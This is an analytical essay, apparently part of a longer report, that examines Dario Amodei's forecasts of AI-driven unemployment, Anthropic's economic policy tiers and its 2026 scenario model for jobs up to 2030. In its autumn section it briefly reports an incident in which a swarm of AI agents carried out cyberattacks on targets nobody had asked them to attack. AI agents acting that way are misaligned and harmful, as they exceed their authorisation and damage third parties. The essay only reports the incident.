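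Amodei's first reason is speed. He writes that in two years AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing almost all the code for some engineers. This understates the early models, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could already write short working programs. The improvement was still enormous, and Claude Opus 4.5 did better on one of Anthropic's hiring tests for engineers than any applicant ever had. But Amodei concedes that engineers do much more than write code, and that speed alone would only make the transition more painful. Speed could explain a jump in unemployment, but not why the unemployed would fail to find work later.

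Whether workers can adapt depends largely on how many kinds of work AI can do. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require different knowledge but similar general abilities, so someone who loses one of these jobs would normally try for another, but AI can disrupt all three at once. Amodei adds that farmers could move to factories because machines could not yet do factory work, whereas AI will also be good at many of the new jobs that would normally replace the old ones.

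He also thinks AI is moving up the range of human ability. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at programming, and he sees the same progression starting in other office work. A worker can learn a new trade but can't easily become more intelligent, so he fears that the least able will form an "underclass" with no work or very low pay.

This is the weakest of his reasons, because it confuses ability with experience. A first-year analyst is usually bright but has not yet learned the job. Across the whole economy, AI is not starting with low-skilled jobs either. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviewed earlier research and found that well-paid occupations requiring higher education were consistently the most exposed, so for now a van driver who did poorly at school is safer than a graduate with good grades.

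The last reason is that AI companies can fix the weaknesses that would otherwise leave work for people. If a machine makes widgets but somebody has to load the raw material, that person still has a job. These companies look for such gaps, collect examples of the tasks their models fail at, and train the next model on them. Amodei recalls that image models used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and that many people assumed the flaw was permanent. He writes that developers fix almost all such weaknesses quickly, often within a few months.

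But more training can't close every gap. A hospital may need a radiologist to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, however good the software is, and Tawil notes that demand for radiologists has grown.

### A junior analyst looks for a new field

Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute", meaning that it can replace human work across most occupations, whereas a threshing machine could replace only people who threshed.

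Imagine a 23-year-old analyst who loses her job in 2027 because her bank now uses AI to build its financial models. If the AI could do nothing else, she could apply to a consulting firm, which also hires people who read quickly, handle numbers and write clearly. But the consulting firm has the same AI and has cut its own graduate hiring, and so has the local law firm. Suppose each of these three fields used to hire 100 graduates a year. If AI halves hiring in finance alone, the other two can absorb the 50 people left over by each hiring a quarter more than usual. If it halves hiring in all three, 150 people are left over and none of the three fields is growing.

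She could go to law school, but that takes three years, so she would have to guess in 2027 what lawyers will still be doing in 2030. Or she could take a new kind of job, such as checking AI-built financial models for mistakes. According to Tawil, 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. A general substitute would do the most damage in new professions like hers, because checking a financial model takes much the same abilities as building one. If the next version of the AI can do both, her new profession lasts a year or two.

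That leaves work that needs a body or a human presence. She could train as an electrician or a nurse, but that takes years. Amodei thinks AI will speed up the development of robots, so physical work may not be safe for long. He was more optimistic six days earlier, when he told the Wall Street Journal that he expected more jobs in the physical world. He is less certain about work that benefits from a human touch, but doubts there is enough of it to employ nearly everybody. He mentions that his sister found Claude had a better bedside manner than her doctors during a difficult pregnancy. One patient's experience is weak evidence about a labour market, but AI is already widely used in customer service.

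So the analyst runs out of options only if AI learns each new kind of work before employers have hired many people to do it. Amodei gives reasons to expect this but doesn't estimate how long a new job would last.

Manning and Aguirre are more optimistic about people like her. They rated 356 US occupations by how easily workers could cope with losing a job, based on their savings, age, transferable skills and the number of jobs nearby. Of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations that rated above the median. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative staff, were highly exposed and poorly equipped to cope with losing a job.

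Their method assumes part of what Amodei disputes, because it counts skills as more useful if official projections show growth in the occupations where people could use them. If AI disrupts those occupations too, the analyst's skills are worth less than the rating suggests. Her savings would still help, mainly by letting her search for longer, but she would count as unemployed while she searched. A worker with no savings might take the first shop job available and immediately stop counting as unemployed. The workers best able to cope could therefore add more to the unemployment rate than those who suffer most.

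### The amount of work is not fixed

After the 2025 warning, some critics accused Amodei of the "lump of labour" fallacy. When AI makes something cheaper, customers either buy more of it or have money left to spend on something else, and both can create jobs. Tawil quotes David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, who thinks demand for health care, education and computer code "appears almost limitless". He also cites a study suggesting that Finnish companies that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23%, because they used the machines to make new products. (Some of those jobs may have come from competitors that did not automate, so the total gain could be smaller.)

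Amodei agrees that the amount of work is not fixed, but he argues that AI could do the additional work as well. The charge of fallacy therefore fails, because people will not necessarily get that work.

The answer is complete only once AI can do nearly everything. Until then, some of the extra demand will be for work that people still do better, and companies will hire people to do it. Amodei expects this period to be short because he thinks AI could surpass everyone within a year or two. Hassabis's timeline of five to ten years would leave much more time for new jobs to appear. Tawil counts Brynjolfsson, who commented on the essay, among the economists who find it plausible, though far from certain, that AI will create more jobs than it eliminates.

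### Comparative advantage

Economists also argue that people could still find work even if AI were better than them at everything. It can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at every task, because your own time has more valuable uses. Noah Smith, an economics writer, applies this argument to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published in Noahpinion.

In his example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power, or "compute", can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200. Total output is $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the human sees patients, but only $1,000 if the AI sees patients and the human sits idle. The doctor therefore keeps her job, even though the AI would produce five times as much doing it.

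Her wage depends on how scarce compute is:

highest wage an employer will pay = compute needed to replace the worker × price of compute.

The AI does the work of five doctors, so replacing one takes a fifth of its compute. If all of that compute costs $2,000 an hour, replacing her costs $400, which is more than an hour of her work is worth. If compute becomes so plentiful that the total falls to $150, replacing her costs $30, and she can't earn more than that. If the total falls to $30, replacing her costs $6. The federal minimum wage is $7.25, so no employer could legally pay her little enough to compete with the AI.

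Smith expects compute to stay expensive, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it. He says only that well-paid jobs for everyone are possible, and worries that data centres could outbid people for energy and land.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out the long-run version mathematically. He borrowed Amodei's image of AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center" and asked what would happen if people traded with it. In his model, AI eventually takes part in all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or advancing science, and does most of it. People may keep some of the rest, perhaps in hospitality or the arts, because compute has better uses. Wages end up higher on average than before such AI existed, but they stop rising with the economy. Labour's share of national income can be no more than

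human work ÷ (compute + human work),

with human work measured by the compute needed to replace it. If there is nine times as much compute as human work, the limit is 10%. If there is 999 times as much, it is 0.1%.

Compute is still far less plentiful than that. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for the whole economy and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain, so all those computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. This comparison understates what AI can replace, because companies have built many data centres since those estimates and a model can draft a report without imitating a whole brain. Still, it suggests that scarce compute could protect some jobs for a while.

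Amodei replies that the argument starts to break down if AI is thousands of times more productive than people. Even small costs of dealing with a human might then outweigh the benefit, and wages might be very low. The point about costs is sound in principle. *Five misunderstandings about AI's labor impacts* gives the example of chimpanzees, which nobody employs because training and communicating with them would cost more than their work is worth. But people, unlike chimpanzees, understand instructions, and very capable AI should make it cheaper to train and supervise them.

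The point about wages does not support a forecast of high unemployment, because people who work for very little, or who give up looking for work, do not count as unemployed. Amodei's reply therefore supports a forecast of poverty and inequality better than one of 10% unemployment, unless minimum wages or benefits stop pay from falling.

Restrepo's model is no better at predicting unemployment in 2030, because it assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work. It therefore can't show whether a laid-off analyst will find a job in the next five years. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, but Amodei's essay does not mention his model.

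### Slow adoption

The best reason to doubt a five-year forecast is that new technologies usually spread slowly. Tawil notes that manufacturers took more than forty years to redesign their factories to make the most of electricity. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, sees no support in theory or data for forecasts of an imminent productivity boom. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. One difficulty is that even a model that is right 99% of the time may need a person to check all its work, because nobody knows beforehand where the mistakes are.

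Amodei had allowed for adoption lags at Davos, but in his essay he argues that they only delay AI's effects and that start-ups will overtake slow companies. There is some evidence for the claim about start-ups. Tawil describes an experiment in which researchers from INSEAD and Harvard Business School trained randomly chosen start-ups in uses of AI, and those companies earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. The result shows that small companies can gain a lot from AI quickly, but not that they take business from large employers.

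In his first point, he underestimates how much time matters. In the earlier example, losing 13 million entry-level jobs over five years raised unemployment to 5.8% if everyone affected took a year to find other work. If the same losses took twenty years, only 650,000 of these workers would be unemployed at any moment, and the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%. Many of the jobs could also disappear as workers retire, and students could choose different degrees.

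AI had not clearly affected US jobs by July 2026, as Anthropic's own head of economics acknowledged. This could be because adoption is slow, or because jobs hold up until AI can do the last few per cent of the work.

### How the argument changed after May 2025

| | Axios interview, May 2025 | Essay, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at risk | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | The same |
| Period | One to five years | The same |
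| Unemployment rate | 10–20% | None given |
| Economic growth | 10% a year | 10–20% a year |
| How jobs disappear | Companies stop hiring, then replace staff | AI takes over the remaining parts of jobs; start-ups with few staff overtake larger companies |
| Why new jobs may not make up for the losses | Speed and breadth | Speed, breadth, rising ability and the filling of gaps |
| Proposed tax | About 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use | Progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, with no rate |

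The May account was mainly about employers. Axios's reporters wrote only one sentence saying that AI would be faster and broader than earlier technologies. In the essay, Amodei developed this idea into an argument about what happens to workers after their jobs disappear. That matters for a forecast of high unemployment because unemployment depends on both how many jobs disappear and how many of the people affected stay out of work, and in May he had said little about the second. The essay gives reasons to expect many to stay out of work, but Amodei doesn't estimate how many, so nobody can calculate an unemployment rate from his argument.

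In the essay, Amodei also describes employers as having more choice. In May, the reporters wrote of employers noticing the savings and replacing people "almost overnight". Amodei now distinguishes companies that use AI to do the same work with fewer people from those that use it to do more with the same staff, and hopes Anthropic can steer some customers towards the second approach. He suggests that employers move staff to other roles instead of laying them off, and that very rich companies might one day keep paying people whose work they no longer need.

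The essay does not include the May account's sequence, in which hiring falls before layoffs begin. That sequence made the May forecast easier to check, because a fall in junior hiring would be an early sign that it was coming true. Amodei asks in the essay for better and faster data on job losses, but he does not say which figures would show he was wrong.

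## What Amodei and Anthropic said about jobs after Davos

Amodei gave no unemployment rate in his main statements on jobs after Davos. In May 2026 he talked about why automation might leave people with plenty to do. In June he wrote that large and lasting job losses were a real possibility, and in December he said the risk to jobs might be a reason to introduce AI more slowly. Anthropic published a 10% unemployment figure in June, but as a point at which the government should do more, not as a forecast.

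### May: the last 10% of a job

On 5 May Amodei appeared on stage with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic press briefing on financial services in New York. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job", and that 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he was recalling arguments by the economists Alex Imas of the University of Chicago and Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo.

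The tenfold figure comes from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much faster a whole program runs when engineers speed up one part of it. Applied to a job, it is

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s),

where p is the share of the work that AI takes over and s is how many times faster AI does that share. If AI takes over 90% and does it almost instantly, p ÷ s is close to zero and the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten. A lawyer who used to spend 40 hours on a case now spends four. But if she needs another four hours to check what the AI wrote, the case takes eight hours and she is only five times as productive.

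She keeps her job only if clients want that much more legal work, and Amodei's case for that extra demand relied on the Jevons paradox. In the nineteenth century, the British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for cheaper steam power. Applied to human work instead of coal, the argument is that AI makes legal services cheaper, so people buy more of them and law firms need at least as many lawyers as before.

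This requires customers to buy much more when prices fall. Suppose 100 lawyers handle 1,000 cases a year, and their pay makes up half the price of a case, with rent, insurance and profit making up the rest. If AI cuts the hours per case by 90%, the price falls by only 45%. Clients would have to bring ten times as many cases at that price to keep all 100 lawyers busy. If they brought twice as many, 20 lawyers could do all the work. Some of the other 80 might find work in other occupations.

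The coal comparison also has a limit. More efficient steam engines increased demand for coal because they still ran on it. Once railways switched to diesel, cheaper transport no longer increased that demand. So the paradox can protect lawyers' jobs while AI helps them do their work, but not once AI can do the work without them.

Amodei had made much the same point at Davos, where he said that the 10% of software engineering still done by humans was "not going to last forever". The two remarks don't contradict each other, because one describes a job that AI has mostly automated and the other describes what happens once AI has automated all of it. But a banker who heard only the New York remark would have been much less worried than someone who had heard him in January.

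He also warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, and that when you strain a system more than usual, "it's possible you get these weird behaviors and this big disruption". Lichtenberg thought this undermined the optimistic part of his argument, since employers need time to find new demand and workers need time to retrain. Lichtenberg also pointed out that cheaper legal services might help a firm's partners but hurt first-year associates, whose document-review work would be gone.

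That second point matters most for the 2025 forecast. A law firm with far more cases might hire additional experienced lawyers and still not need beginners. Half of all entry-level office jobs could therefore disappear even if the Jevons paradox held for the profession as a whole.

Both men favoured government-funded retraining and some form of wage support for people who have to take worse jobs. Dimon cited the aid for workers who lost jobs after the North American Free Trade Agreement as a model, but conceded that it had not worked, because the benefits were too hard to get.

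### Why he sounded more optimistic

Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei might have changed his tone because new evidence had changed his mind, or because talk of a "bloodbath" had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon and facing uncertain regulation.

Unemployment was still low a year after the first warning, which was some new evidence. But in his New York remarks, Amodei cited economists' arguments rather than employment figures.

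The commercial explanation became more popular over the summer. In June, IT之家's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026), a Chinese news report, relayed a Business Insider article that linked the softer tone of several AI executives, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, to their companies' plans to go public. In September, Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing a share sale and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market.

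That figure is half of the $60 trillion value Amodei put on all human labour in his January essay. Investors who take it seriously must expect AI to do much of the work people are now paid for. The share sale therefore gave Anthropic reasons both to reassure the public about jobs and to tell investors how much work its models could take over.

The change may also have been smaller than the headline suggested. The January essay already included the example of the remaining 10% and another point Amodei made in New York, that companies can use AI either to cut costs or to do more with the same staff. Kahn had reported the second point at the time. In New York, Amodei chose the more hopeful parts of an argument he had already published, and five weeks later he returned to the rest of it.

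### June: job losses that last

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is "a decent possibility" that AI will cause "significant enduring job loss" despite everyone's efforts to prevent it. He added that this might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human thinking so broadly.

The word "enduring" matters because Amodei had not said in 2025 or at Davos how long high unemployment would last. Ten years of 10% unemployment would mean that many people never get a career, whereas three months of it would be a bad recession.

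In other respects the warning had become vaguer. He gave no unemployment rate, share of jobs or date for the losses. "Significant" could mean two million people or twenty million, and people use "a decent possibility" for chances from perhaps 20% to 50%. He gave a timetable only for the technology. If AI's improvement continued for another year or two, he expected models that amounted to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

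A footnote shows that the New York remarks had changed his view little. In it, he writes that the pace of AI may overwhelm the usual ways economies adapt, including the Jevons paradox.

He also objected to being seen as a "prophet of doom" and said he had warned about jobs so that governments and companies could prepare. As a hopeful sign, he mentioned teams of a few people who had built businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. These businesses are good evidence that AI can create wealth, but they employ so few people that they are weak evidence it will create jobs.

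His proposals had grown more detailed since he first suggested a "token tax". He wanted better official statistics on AI and jobs, then incentives to keep people in work, and finally, if demand for human labour fell permanently, long-term income support for a large part of the labour force. He thought the country should readily accept some inefficiency to slow job losses, because AI would probably make up for that inefficiency. He thought people's need for purpose mattered more in the end than their need for money, but that policy could do little to meet it beyond buying time.

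### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic published its Economic Policy Framework alongside the essay. The framework sorts its proposals for the United States into three tiers by how badly AI disrupts the labour market, and uses the unemployment rate as the "primary trigger" for moving between them (Anthropic, 2026).

| Tier | Unemployment rate | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with people changing jobs faster than usual | Investment accounts for all Americans, perhaps including shares in AI companies; wage insurance; tax credits for employers that keep staff and move them to new roles; training grants; easier licensing; better job matching |
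| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, extended automatically; help for the worst-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out or who can't find a first job; rules to slow displacement |
| 3 | "Exceeding historical peaks" | Income support that can last for years; more public jobs in fields such as care and teaching; possibly new taxes, a universal basic income or a public fund with stakes in AI |

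The 10% in the second tier is part of a scenario to plan for, not a forecast. Anthropic gives no date or probability for any tier and writes that nobody can know today which scenario will unfold. The figure probably comes from past recessions, since the company labels this tier "recession-level disruption" and unemployment reached about 10% in both 1982 and 2009. Amodei may have had the same benchmark in mind at Davos, though he did not say so.

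The third tier has no number, and "historical peaks" could mean several things. Unemployment would have to exceed 14.8% to pass the pandemic peak of April 2020, or about 25% to pass the usual figure for 1933. The 20% at the top of Amodei's 2025 range is above the pandemic peak but below the 1933 figure.

The Davos scenario's unemployment rate puts it in the second tier, but only the third tier's description combines very high unemployment with record output. The distinction affects policy because the government borrows to pay benefits in an ordinary recession until jobs come back, but needs permanent sources of money if output is booming and the jobs are not coming back.

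Anthropic recognises this difficulty and warns that some early measures could make a lasting change worse by tying people's income more closely to employment just as jobs become scarcer. Tax credits for keeping staff, for example, make sense if a bank will need its analysts again in two years. If it won't, the government is paying the bank to delay the analysts' search for other work. Officials would have to guess which situation they were in, and the unemployment rate looks the same in both.

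The unemployment rate is also an awkward trigger because it can fall when people leave the labour force. This was part of the reason it fell to 4% in November 2026, below even the first tier, although the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, according to PBS News' *Economy 'closer to 1920s' than we should be comfortable with, economist warns* (2026). Anthropic therefore also wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and labour's share of national income, but it sets no thresholds for them.

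Anthropic acknowledges that the evidence for the individual measures is uneven. Wage insurance tops up the pay of someone who loses a job and takes a worse-paid one. In the United States it seems to have got people back to work and may have paid for itself, but results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Traditional government retraining has a mixed record, while short courses linked to particular employers have raised incomes significantly. Longer unemployment benefits are probably the best-supported proposal. During the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic, they helped families keep up essential spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work.

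The framework gives much less prominence to the 3% token tax Amodei had suggested. It lists a levy on AI use as one of several possible sources of revenue in the third tier, for which Anthropic was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". The company did say it was willing to pay its fair share.

Its most unusual proposal is to slow job losses directly. If disruption reached the second tier, Anthropic would support government rules and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement" at individual firms. These rules and incentives would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Slowing the losses should work in principle, since fewer people would be looking for work at the same time.

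A rule that slows job losses would help most when unemployment is at 5 or 6%, but Congress would have the least reason to pass it then. By the time unemployment reaches 10%, millions of people have already lost their jobs, and the rule would not bring those jobs back.

Anthropic also promised $150 million of its own money for a national fellowship programme for people early in their careers. It announced the programme on a web page called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which has the same title as Amodei's essay. If each fellow cost $50,000 a year, the money would fund 3,000 people for one year, while even the lowest estimate puts two million entry-level jobs at risk. On the same page, Anthropic concedes that all these measures together might not be enough to guarantee full employment.

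### Autumn: slowing AI down

In September and November, Amodei published two essays calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI and links to the economic scenarios Anthropic had just published. However, two developments unrelated to jobs convinced him to slow down. One was AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and the other was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

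In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes five principles for legislation, none of which is about employment. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and the overall pace of progress.

Slower progress could still help workers if Amodei was right in January that the speed of AI is a large part of what would stop them from adapting. But his plan would slow the development of new models, and employers could keep cutting jobs using existing ones. If companies were using as little of the models' ability as he estimated at Davos, job losses could continue for several years even if no company trained a better model.

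News outlets kept repeating the 2025 forecast. In its June report on the policy essay, IT之家 repeated the predicted loss of half of entry-level office jobs and 10 to 20% unemployment, but made clear that these were earlier predictions. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, presented a very similar warning as news on 25 November. The jobs and the five-year limit match those in the May 2025 Axios article, although Puri wrote "growing numbers" of workers instead of half, so this was probably the old forecast. The article is therefore poor evidence that Amodei had renewed his timetable that month.

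On 7 December, news outlets reported new remarks by Amodei, which AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei opposes a unilateral AI pause unless China joins* (2026) traces to Bloomberg. According to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a brief Chinese report, Amodei said that AI deployment might have to slow down because of the risks to employment. He also said that the United States should not pause AI development alone. He thought a global agreement to pause was extremely unlikely but worth attempting.

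Most of the coverage was about the pause. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, emphasised that Amodei would support a pause if it was verifiable and included China, while AIAIAI.FYI's headline described the same position as opposition to a pause without China. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) led with jobs but conflated the two subjects by reporting that he opposed a unilateral halt to deployment. In the Chinese report, he opposed a unilateral halt to development. These differ because a country could keep training better models while limiting how quickly employers replace staff with them, and it would not need China's agreement to do so.

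Neither 格隆汇 nor EconoTimes reports an unemployment rate or a date, and neither says whether Amodei wanted deployment to slow immediately or only if unemployment rose. If he meant immediately, with unemployment at 4%, he had gone well beyond Anthropic's framework, under which the government would start managing the pace of displacement only when unemployment reached about 10%.

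## Anthropic's September 2026 model: what it takes to reach 10% unemployment

More than a year after Amodei's first warning, Anthropic's economists came closest to supplying the calculation missing from his unemployment figures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions, called modest, substantial and extreme change. Unemployment passes 10% only in the extreme scenario.

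The paper gives no probability for any of the three, so the model shows what would have to be true of AI, employers and workers for unemployment to reach 10%, but not whether that will happen.

### From tasks to unemployment

The model treats every job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page where visitors can run the model on their own assumptions, uses a nurse as its example. AI can't bathe a patient, so she still does that herself. It can augment her work on discharge instructions and automate ordering the ward's supplies. It may also create new tasks, such as reviewing an AI-proposed care plan.

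Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. Knowledge workers, in management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62.4% of the total. Everyone else, such as builders, cleaners and drivers, does work that AI does not directly affect in the model. The amount of work that passes from people to AI is roughly

work lost to AI = reach × adoption × automated share × (1 − new tasks per automated task).

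Reach is the share of all human work that AI can affect, and adoption is the share of that work for which people use AI. In the extreme scenario, the result is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.27, or 27% of the work people did before AI. The result is about 7% in the substantial scenario and 1% in the modest one.

Fewer than 27% of workers have to change occupation, because much knowledge work remains. In a simplified example, 100 workers each do one unit of work, 62 in knowledge work and 38 elsewhere. AI takes over 27 units of knowledge work, leaving 35 units there and 73 overall. If the 100 workers spread evenly over those 73 units, 52 end up outside knowledge work, 14 more than before. This matches NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), which reports that nearly 14% of workers lose their jobs to AI in the extreme scenario and that fewer than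 half of them find new ones.

Unemployment rises because moving takes time:

unemployment rate = 3.8% + share of workers displaced − share of workers who have already moved.

Without AI, the unemployment rate is 3.8%. In the substantial scenario, AI displaces 2.5% of workers, and most of them (1.8% of all workers) have found work in the other group by 2030, so unemployment rises by less than a percentage point. In the extreme scenario, AI displaces 14 of every 100 workers, and about 8 of those 14 are still looking for work.

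A laid-off knowledge worker's chance of finding a job in any month is

chance of a job = chance in knowledge work + μ × chance elsewhere,

where "chance elsewhere" is that of a job seeker who already comes from the other group, and μ measures how far an outsider falls short of it. Korinek and colleagues estimate μ at 0.17 from government survey data for 2010 to 2019. They lower it to 0.04 in the extreme scenario, partly because so many people would be trying to switch at once. Construction firms could then be desperate for staff and a former analyst would hardly benefit.

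### The three scenarios and Amodei's figures

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
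| Knowledge workers' wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

At Davos, Amodei paired 10% unemployment with growth of 5 to 10%. In the substantial scenario, growth is in that range but unemployment is below 5%. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is slightly above 10%, but growth is 15.4%, which is within the 10 to 20% range in his January essay.

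The growth figures match better when averaged over the whole period. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 40% between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or about 10% a year, and growth reaches 15.4% only in the last year. Korinek and colleagues also ran a version in which investors are slower to supply machines and data centres. In that version, GDP ends up 21.3% above the no-AI path instead of 32.4%, so growth averages about 7.5% a year. They don't give an unemployment rate for it, but the rate is probably still around 12%, because the number of people who need to change occupation doesn't depend on the supply of capital. This version is the paper's closest match to Amodei's Davos combination of growth and unemployment, and its average wage is 9.2% lower than it would have been without AI.

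No scenario reaches 20% unemployment, the top of the range Axios reported in May 2025, though the extreme scenario comes close among knowledge workers alone. Visitors to the web page can choose harsher assumptions, and Gizmodo found in *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* that the furthest settings give an economy 50% larger than today's and unemployment of nearly 30%.

The model can't be used to test the forecast that half of entry-level office jobs will disappear, because it doesn't distinguish junior from senior staff. In the extreme scenario, the number of knowledge jobs falls by 21.5%, which would be about 22 million jobs at May 2025 employment levels. By comparison, half of all entry-level office jobs would be 13 million on ITIF's broad count.

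### What the extreme scenario requires

| Assumption | Today or recent past | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: share of all work AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption: share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on a task done with AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50–75% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
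| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Ease of changing occupation (μ) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

In the extreme scenario, the technical paper assumes that AI can affect 80% of knowledge work and that people use it for 60% of that. AI therefore handles about half of knowledge work in practice, nine-tenths of it without a person. This is much less automation than Anthropic's web page suggests when it describes AI in this scenario as more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge tasks and as doing nearly all of them autonomously.

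For unemployment to reach exactly 10%, AI would have to do about a quarter of all tasks, or 40% of knowledge work, which is slightly less than in the extreme scenario. This assumes that the same proportion of displaced workers stay unemployed as in that scenario. The paper's starting values imply that AI did about 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026 (0.14 × 0.10). Reaching 25% by January 2030 would require an eighteenfold increase in three and a half years.

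Adoption is probably harder to achieve than reach. The 14% comes from late 2025 data on what people used Claude for, and models have improved a great deal since, but companies change more slowly. *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending. They show that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1%. Businesses that pay for AI may also use it for far less than 60% of the work it could do. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR that he expects the technology to get "really, really good" but to enter the economy more slowly. If reach grew to 50% but adoption only to 20%, AI would do 10% of all tasks, less than in the substantial scenario.

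The assumption about new tasks matters just as much. Korinek and colleagues cite research finding that new tasks kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but that there were only about half as many from 1987 to 2017. The extreme scenario assumes no new tasks, which has no precedent in that research but is consistent with Amodei's argument in January that AI would take over new tasks as well. If AI created one new task for every two it automated, about 6 workers in 100 would have to change occupation instead of 14, and unemployment would stay just under 10% even if none of the 6 had found work by 2030.

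If AI spreads at the substantial scenario's pace, even harsh conditions for workers would not raise unemployment to 10%. With 90% automation and no new tasks, only 4 or 5 workers in 100 would need to move to other work, and unemployment would be about 8% if all of them were still looking.

The extreme scenario assumes that employers outside knowledge work advertise half of the extra jobs they need to fill each month, compared with a tenth in the modest scenario. Hospitals, builders and hauliers can't always expand that fast, and slower hiring would push unemployment above the scenario's 11.9%.

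The automated share appears in the formula for lost work but not in the one for productivity:

productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × reach × adoption × gain per task,

where 0.6 is labour's share of income before AI and the last term is in logarithms (0.8 in the extreme scenario, which means that each task takes less than half the resources). A company that uses AI to help its staff gets the same productivity gain as one that uses AI to replace them. In the model, therefore, fast growth neither requires nor prevents high unemployment.

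### Pay cuts instead of layoffs

When AI reduces the demand for knowledge workers, employers can cut either pay or staff, and the result depends heavily on which they choose. Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with the same AI and the same adoption, changing only how fast knowledge workers' pay falls towards the level at which employers would keep them all.

| How fast the pay gap closes | Knowledge workers' pay compared with no AI | Unemployment, knowledge workers | Unemployment, all workers |
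|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| By half each year (main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| By a quarter each year | −2.9% | 21.7% | 13.9% |
| By a tenth each year | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

AI could do half of all knowledge work while unemployment fell to 3.1%, lower than it was when Amodei gave either figure. But the people affected would earn 42% less than they otherwise would have.

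Nobody knows which row is most realistic. Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests that pay adjusts slowly. People who lose a job and find another typically earn 10 to 20% less, which suggests that it adjusts faster. Korinek and colleagues chose a value in between and acknowledge that economists have not agreed on one. They argue that pay becomes more flexible in large and lasting upheavals, noting that pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020. Forecasting 10% unemployment therefore also means forecasting that pay will fall too slowly to save the jobs, and Amodei has not argued for this.

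### What 10,980 Americans expect

Anthropic also commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 10,980 US adults in August 2026. Respondents predicted when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They also predicted how much people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

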